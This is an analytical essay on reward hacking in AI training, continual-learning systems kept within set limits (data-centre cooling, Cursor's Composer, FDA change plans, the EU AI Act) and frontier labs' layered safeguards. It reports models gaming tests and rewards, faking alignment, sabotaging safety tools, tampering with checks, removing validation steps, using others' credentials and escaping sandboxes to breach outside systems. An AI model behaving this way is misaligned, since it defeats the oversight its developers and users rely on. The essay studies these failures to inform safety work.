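*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes findings that models that learned to cheat also began to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one case in which a model produced a weak version of a tool for detecting misaligned models, probably to avoid detection itself.

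Anthropic tried to repair the damage with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. This only partly worked, because the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model still learns to cheat on the tasks, but the cheating doesn't spread into sabotage or deception. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect, according to the title of The Decoder's article. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its instructions, but learns only how to pass tests when it cheats with permission.

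Jose and Stastny reproduced the main pattern with Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct, and inoculation prompts lowered the score to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried giving the model the same message earlier, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view in many kinds of test, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the earlier cheating models. A model's stated view of a rule is therefore poor evidence of how later training will affect the model.

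The replication by Golechha and colleagues had less clear results: their open models learned to cheat consistently, but showed wider misconduct unevenly. One version of Olmo 32B framed a human colleague for a legal violation in 27% of simulated cases, but gave misaligned answers only 1% to 3% of the time on two sets of questions. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompts had no measurable benefit in that replication, so whether they work may depend on the model or the details of training.

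A remedy that seems to work may only make the misconduct harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, such as insecure code, and tried several remedies. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Models trained with inoculation prompts also still gave misaligned answers to certain prompts, including some that resembled the inoculation prompt but had the opposite meaning. These models learned from examples, and training closer to reinforcement learning reduced the problem without eliminating it.

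A more direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used a separate agent to search its coding environments for exploits, closed the gaps it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. The model can't earn reward through the closed gaps, but others may remain, and during training the model may become better at finding them than the agent was.

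### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can spread without any change to a model's weights when agents read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, so an honest agent had to accept failure.

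Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which automatically labelled any program that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would both put more cheats in the record and lead more agents to cheat. But in a controlled version, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

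Much of the effect came from learning what the check would accept. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated when the instructions left out that sentence. These agents received no reward, but the word "accepted" seems to have had much the same effect as a reward.

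Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejected code was still in the record, where agents could see how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

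Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Over the following rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this may not have been copying, because in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

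How long a cheating habit lasts matters for agents that learn from saved experience. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting again with short notes removed most of the effect, though a memory that stored the accepted code itself might preserve it.

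Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, covered in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently make cheating rare, but an agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities will still cheat about six times a week if it has 100 opportunities a day.

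### When the check is within reach

The evidence from training fits the penalty condition well. Models learned to respect a limit when a reliable check outside their control made the penalty for each violation larger than the gain, and they learned to ignore the same limit when the reward depended only on the result. A system that can edit itself may also be able to change the check. If it disables the check, $q$ falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter violations.

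This has already happened on a small scale in work on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues added a check to catch false reports by the agent, and one rewritten version interfered with the check instead of correcting the false reporting. Because the search favours agents that score well, an edit that defeats a check can do as well as one that makes the agent report truthfully. Zhang and colleagues had prevented agents from editing the archive or the way parents were chosen. The check, its records and update gates need the same protection.

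Even if a system can't tamper with a check, the check may teach it to obey only when it expects to be checked. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. The two sets made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and in both, another authority, such as the company's leadership, wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If each copy then did more of what its own documents said the grader rewarded than the other copy did, the model was following the grader.

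This difference grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's tendency to follow other authorities changed much less. The difference also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. The early version was much less sensitive to this belief.

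The penalised models in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* may have learned to respect permissions, or just that somebody penalises violations. Their good results on new tasks fit both explanations. An ordinary safety test can't easily show which is right, because a model that recognises the test may also expect a grader. Testers would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether it still stays within the limit.

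## Systems in use that keep learning within declared bounds

Researchers running an experiment can set up the conflict between reward and limit and record every violation, but a company whose system learns from live use has to find violations while customers depend on the system. The most detailed public accounts of how this works cover cooling plants, a coding assistant and a small number of medical devices.

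### Cooling plants

In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators checked and applied each recommendation by hand. This took too much effort, so in 2018 the company let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and any that break constraints written by the operators. It then sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints. Operators can take over at any time, which returns control to the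 older rules.

The local check works like a simple shield, and retraining the neural networks can't weaken it because it doesn't depend on them. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. This is measured against the plants' own performance before AI control, so any other changes in those months also affect the figure. One of Google's operators praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to produce colder water, but if the system's first winter began partway through the trial, that would also make it seem to improve. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier Google figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendations,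 was criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

The 2018 system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it did, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits the system because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. The economics survey relies instead on two later trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. One was at a university campus's chiller plant, and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

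In these trials, the learning controller BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The engineers discarded data from the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. The engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so an average plant might have saved more.

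### How the cooling limits worked

BCOOLER had 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting sensor measurements, such as water temperatures. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within the limits on commands. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on the 24 measurements over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded any combination that it predicted would break a limit, and chose among the rest mainly by predicted energy use.

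To be cautious, the controller added a margin to the average prediction, equal to the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the limit is 27 °C and the networks predict a peak of 26.6 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. Adding the two gives 27.2 °C, so the controller discards the action. This margin is fairly thin, because if prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time.

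The networks retrained every day on the latest data. The controller explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 on each day it ran the plant. It explored only among actions that had passed both filters, and favoured promising ones whose results were less certain.

Daily retraining could not affect the limits on commands, because a fixed program enforced them. The limits on measurements were less secure, because the networks that predicted violations changed every day, and a bad update could have made both the filter and the policy worse. As a backstop, control went back to Trane's rules if no action passed the filters or if a measurement broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the AI off manually, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

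BCOOLER met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. That is a reasonable standard for a building already running on those rules, but it is far from a guarantee. The trials also provide little evidence about rare accidents, because the controller ran the two plants for only about 90 days in total. Even 90 days without damage would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3% a day.

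### What went wrong in the buildings

The early networks' predictions did not take control actions into account. The historical data came from fixed rules that had used nearly the same settings all year, so a network could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load alone. But it could not predict the effect of switching off a chiller, which was the kind of prediction the controller needed.

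The engineers found this by testing relationships they already understood. For example, they took data from a time when two chillers were running at low load, changed the model's input from two chillers to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use fell as it should. They built a few dozen of these tests, and the combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. This is an update gate, although it tested whether the model had learned cause and effect and didn't count violations. To pass this gate, the engineers cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and stopped training on data from the old rules, even though there was about ten times as much of it.

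The limits caused as much trouble as the learning. Facility managers can usually judge whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down every such judgment as an inequality. Some limits contradicted one another, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rules broke them too. Several times while BCOOLER was learning, the engineers noticed that the old rules produced sensible actions that it was not allowed to take, and they worked with Trane to relax the limits.

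The engineers used a hand-written rule to choose how many chillers to run, and used the networks for the other, faster decisions. The chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run meant predicting two hours ahead.

BCOOLER also learned to correct for faulty sensors. In one case the supply water had a limit of 45 °F, and the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main sensor. This was correct because the main sensor defined the limit. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, BCOOLER would still have kept that sensor's reading at 45 °F while the water was too warm, so somebody else has to make sure that the reading is right.

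Other operators have since tried similar systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14–21% from a policy trained on recorded data and used in a working data centre. The 2024 power-systems review mentions learned cooling control at sites of the telecoms company TELUS and in a commercial building in Northern Europe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still describes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Much of the work was specific to each building, which probably makes the method expensive to extend to new buildings.

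### A coding assistant that retrains on its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. This reward is harder to measure than a cooling controller's, which comes from an electricity meter.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards, and a training step adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs a set of tests on the new version. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again. The process takes about five hours.

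The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Training on data from an earlier version is more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor already trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which can reproduce a computer very well but are much worse at reproducing the person using it. Live training avoids that problem. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also capture only what users noticed, so an edit with an unnoticed security flaw will stay in the code and count as a success.

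### Two reward hacks in production

Like the models in laboratory studies of reward hacking, Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. One gap involved tool calls, the commands a model sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to send invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

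Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt is then worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

on average, while a broken call is worth 0. With these rewards, a broken call beats an honest attempt on any task where the chance of success is below one half. The model doesn't need to understand any of this. Training makes failed attempts less likely, so other responses become more likely, including the ones that training never marks down. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is never worse.

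In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose reward, whereas questions could not, however many it asked. This hack was harder to fix because users do want a question when their request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

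Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. This is a good argument when the hack annoys users, as both published examples did, and both would also show up in simple counts of broken calls or edits. It is weaker for a hack that pleases users, such as code that looks finished but fails months later, because the complaints then arrive too late or never. Most feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects the delay to grow as agents work alone for longer and receive feedback less often.

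### What a new version of Composer has to pass

The tests before each release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a median request of 390 characters and a median change of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks. Because the tasks are private, they are less likely than public ones to have leaked into the training data.

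The report also describes several narrower tests, which cover ambiguous requests, instruction-following, code quality, interruptions by the user, and questions the model should answer without editing anything. While training Composer 2, the engineers also watched for new habits and added rewards to discourage some of them. At one stage the model was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it had almost stopped using any tool except the command line. None of the tests the report names specifically covers refusing malicious requests, which is where self-training did the most damage in the coding experiments described earlier.

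Releasing a version every five hours would mean about 1,750 updates a year. To be 95% confident that none of them raised the rate of some serious failure above 0.1%, Cursor would need about 10,500 failure-free tests per version, or more than 18 million a year, by the same arithmetic as for other update gates. Cursor doesn't claim anything close to that level of confidence. It checks for significant regressions, which is enough to catch a version that has clearly got worse.

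Models can also decline slowly. The Absolute Zero models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, and Cursor, at one update every five hours, would reach 200 updates in about six weeks. Detecting this kind of decline requires comparing the current model with a fixed older version, on tests that measure the behaviour that is getting worse.

### Changes declared in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Developers of software that could improve with every month of data must therefore either file many submissions or forgo the improvements.

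The FDA handles planned changes to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic structure.

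A plan has to list each intended change, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. Typical changes are retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. For each change, the plan sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in the plan, before anyone has seen the results. The plan must also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the tests would detect those risks.

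The manufacturer usually needs new authorisation for a significant change that is not in the plan. The same applies to a planned change if the manufacturer didn't follow the agreed method or the new version missed the pass mark. Changes to the plan itself generally need authorisation too, and the manufacturer can't use a plan to give a device a new purpose. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

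The plan is in effect a legally enforced update gate, and neither the system nor its manufacturer can loosen its requirements alone. The drawback, as with certified regions, is that someone has to foresee the change.

### One update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the second version performed under the plan. The second version adds a neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

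Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to keep its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) significantly above 30%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears) above 80%. It also required statistical confidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure.

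| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed the test, which was meant to establish that it was unlikely to be much worse than the first. It identified three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, but these differences are too small to show whether it is really better.

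A 10-point margin is wide when sensitivity is only 41%. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the one before, a few updates could remove most of the device's value, which is the bio-creep mentioned earlier. The fixed minimums of 30% and 80% prevent this. Reusing the same 300 patients is efficient and makes the comparison precise, but it becomes riskier with every update, as it does with any reused test cases.

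The pace is also much slower than Cursor's. The first version was authorised in 2024, and the evaluation of the second appeared in July 2026.

### Few devices have plans, and fewer learn by themselves

Most manufacturers don't use the scheme. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. A plan only permits changes, so some of the 43 devices may never have been changed under one.

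Outsiders can't always see what the plans allow. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the devices with plans and described the method for making them for 83%. Only 72% had documents that covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the planned changes, the method, the assessment of risks, and how users would learn of a change.

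Devices that update themselves on live patient data are rarer still, if any are on the market. The FDA's guidance allows for software that changes itself automatically, which it calls continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates. It also allows a device to adapt differently at each hospital. But *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after its release, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. The United States had more than 1,500 marketed devices by June 2026. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

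In medicine, the learning mostly happens at the manufacturer between versions, and people decide when to release the result. These devices are much less adaptive than the cooling controller, which retrained every night on data from the plant it was running. The caution seems justified. The effect of a cooling controller's action can be measured within minutes, but a diagnostic device's mistake may not be discovered until a biopsy or follow-up visit months later, and sometimes it is never discovered.

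### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals directly with systems that keep learning after they go on sale. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a bank's system wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. The bank never learns whether they would have repaid, so the system's future training data contains few examples that could correct the mistake. The article requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to deal with any loops that remain.

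Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. This exception is similar to the FDA's scheme but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A vague description might cover almost any update, which would remove most of the protection that reassessment provides.

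Medical devices must also comply with the EU's device law, which has its own test for significant changes. An update could therefore be acceptable under the AI Act and still require a new assessment as a medical device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. The reform would add change plans to the device law, but these would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate at submission. Changes to the most innovative devices are difficult to anticipate.

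None of these AI Act requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national assessment systems were running late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed requirements include Article 15. Article 43 concerns how to assess compliance with the requirements, so it will have little practical effect until they apply.

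Even then, the rules may not cover the systems that learn fastest. The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", which is one way a system can be classed as high-risk. Its recitals exclude AI intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, so a controller built to cut a cooling bill would probably fall outside the definition unless its failure endangered people. General coding assistants aren't among the listed high-risk uses.

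### Failures that never reach the record

The Trane trials are good evidence that a system can keep learning in a narrow domain and still respect its limits about as well as the rules it replaced. Cursor's results provide similar evidence about usefulness, but little about safety. These cases may overrepresent successes, because Google, Cursor and IMVARIA all chose to publish, and a company whose controller damaged a chiller would have had less reason to do so.

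Compulsory reporting helps reveal faults in medical devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices can therefore pass the FDA's review and still turn out to have faults within months, and an update under a change plan doesn't go through a new review. Nearly all such devices are locked, so these figures aren't evidence that learning is dangerous.

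Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. If a device identified 44% of patients with a disease one year and 40% the next, no single missed diagnosis would look unusual, so no hospital would have a reason to file a report.

Companies could publish how often a cooling plant's local check rejected a command, or how many new versions of a coding model failed their tests. These counts would be more informative about limits than savings or user satisfaction. A rise in rejections would be an early sign that the system was learning behavior outside its limits, even if the checks still blocked it. Google's account of its 2018 system and Cursor's account of Composer don't include these counts.

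## What frontier developers report from their own training

Developers of the most capable language models have begun to publish some figures of this kind, mostly since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation gained access to real organisations. These models write code, use tools and work for hours at a time, and nobody has a proof that covers everything they might do, so developers rely on several safeguards, each of which can fail, and on people who judge whether the evidence for those safeguards is good enough.

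### Several layers instead of a proof

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection, arranged so that the others can limit the harm if one fails. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxing, which means running the model in a sealed computing environment. The model needs wider access once employees use it for practical work, and later when the public does. OpenAI then relies more on controls in the surrounding system and on alignment, which means that the model behaves as its developers intend. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

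The safety review is a check that updates must pass, and a sandbox limits the model's permissions however training changes its weights. Alignment is in the weights, so later training can weaken it, as self-training weakened refusals. As a model gets closer to release, its safety depends more on alignment, the safeguard that updates can most easily change. This is hard to avoid because a model without access to the internet and company files can't do much of the work people want from it.

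How much four layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if one dangerous action in 100 can defeat every layer, perhaps because the model is better at computer security than the people who built them, then at least one in 100 would get through, however good each layer looks on its own.

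Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do, but training against a monitor can teach the model to stop writing down its intentions. OpenAI therefore tests during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

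OpenAI has introduced safety cases to bring the evidence together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case may include proofs, but OpenAI's depend heavily on tests and observation.

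### What the tests can miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence. Fixed tests check for known failures, such as ignoring an explicit refusal of permission. Monitoring training and everyday use can reveal failures that nobody wrote a test for. Finally, OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress.

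A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the obvious worry, that a model behaves better when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they were less useful for estimating how often any one model would ignore a warning.

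Evidence from real use also has gaps. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors miss some failures, and safeguards hide what the model would have done without them, as they do in a cooling plant. OpenAI concedes that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This is a serious limitation for a system that keeps changing, because the evidence becomes less reliable just when people need it to judge a more capable model.

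### The incidents in July and September

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and later breached Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The safeguards in place in July therefore failed to stop the agents for more than a day.

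In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The replay was a favourable test, because engineers had designed the improvements after studying that incident. A new incident on 20 September was more informative. A research model in training gained limited internet access, which its environment was supposed to prevent. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that somebody shut it down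 by hand about two and a half hours later.

Containment failed and monitoring worked, but most of the delay came after a person saw the alert. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It cut frontier training off from the live internet and had teams of its strongest models look for remaining weaknesses. It also built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, whether or not the research program cooperates. This fixes the mechanical part of the September failure, but it can't help if staff still disagree about whether to give the order.

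Outsiders have checked only part of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

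### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

People can change safeguards after incidents like these, but the models are changing at the same time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside estimate of how quickly the models are changing. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data included test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power. METR also held about 15 interviews.

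METR's main calculation uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes these conclusions at length.

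Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 gave a lower estimate, 1.7, because it left out newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The article also reports METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

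METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, then AI alone speeds up progress by

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74,$$

which agrees with the figure of 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's estimates.

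Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on tasks that AI speeds up 12 times, and the rest on things it doesn't speed up at all, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes

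$$\frac{0.5}{12} + 0.5 \approx 0.54$$

of the original time, so it runs only about 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true.

Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without AI, so METR had no control like the frozen editor in the Hyperagents experiment. It attributed the acceleration to AI by ruling out the main alternative explanation and relying on what staff told it. Improved models are helping to build their successors, as recursive self-improvement requires, but they still work mostly as assistants, and people direct the process. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon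 might.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, since a faster race would worsen the risk METR was measuring, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

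### Why speed matters when people do the checking

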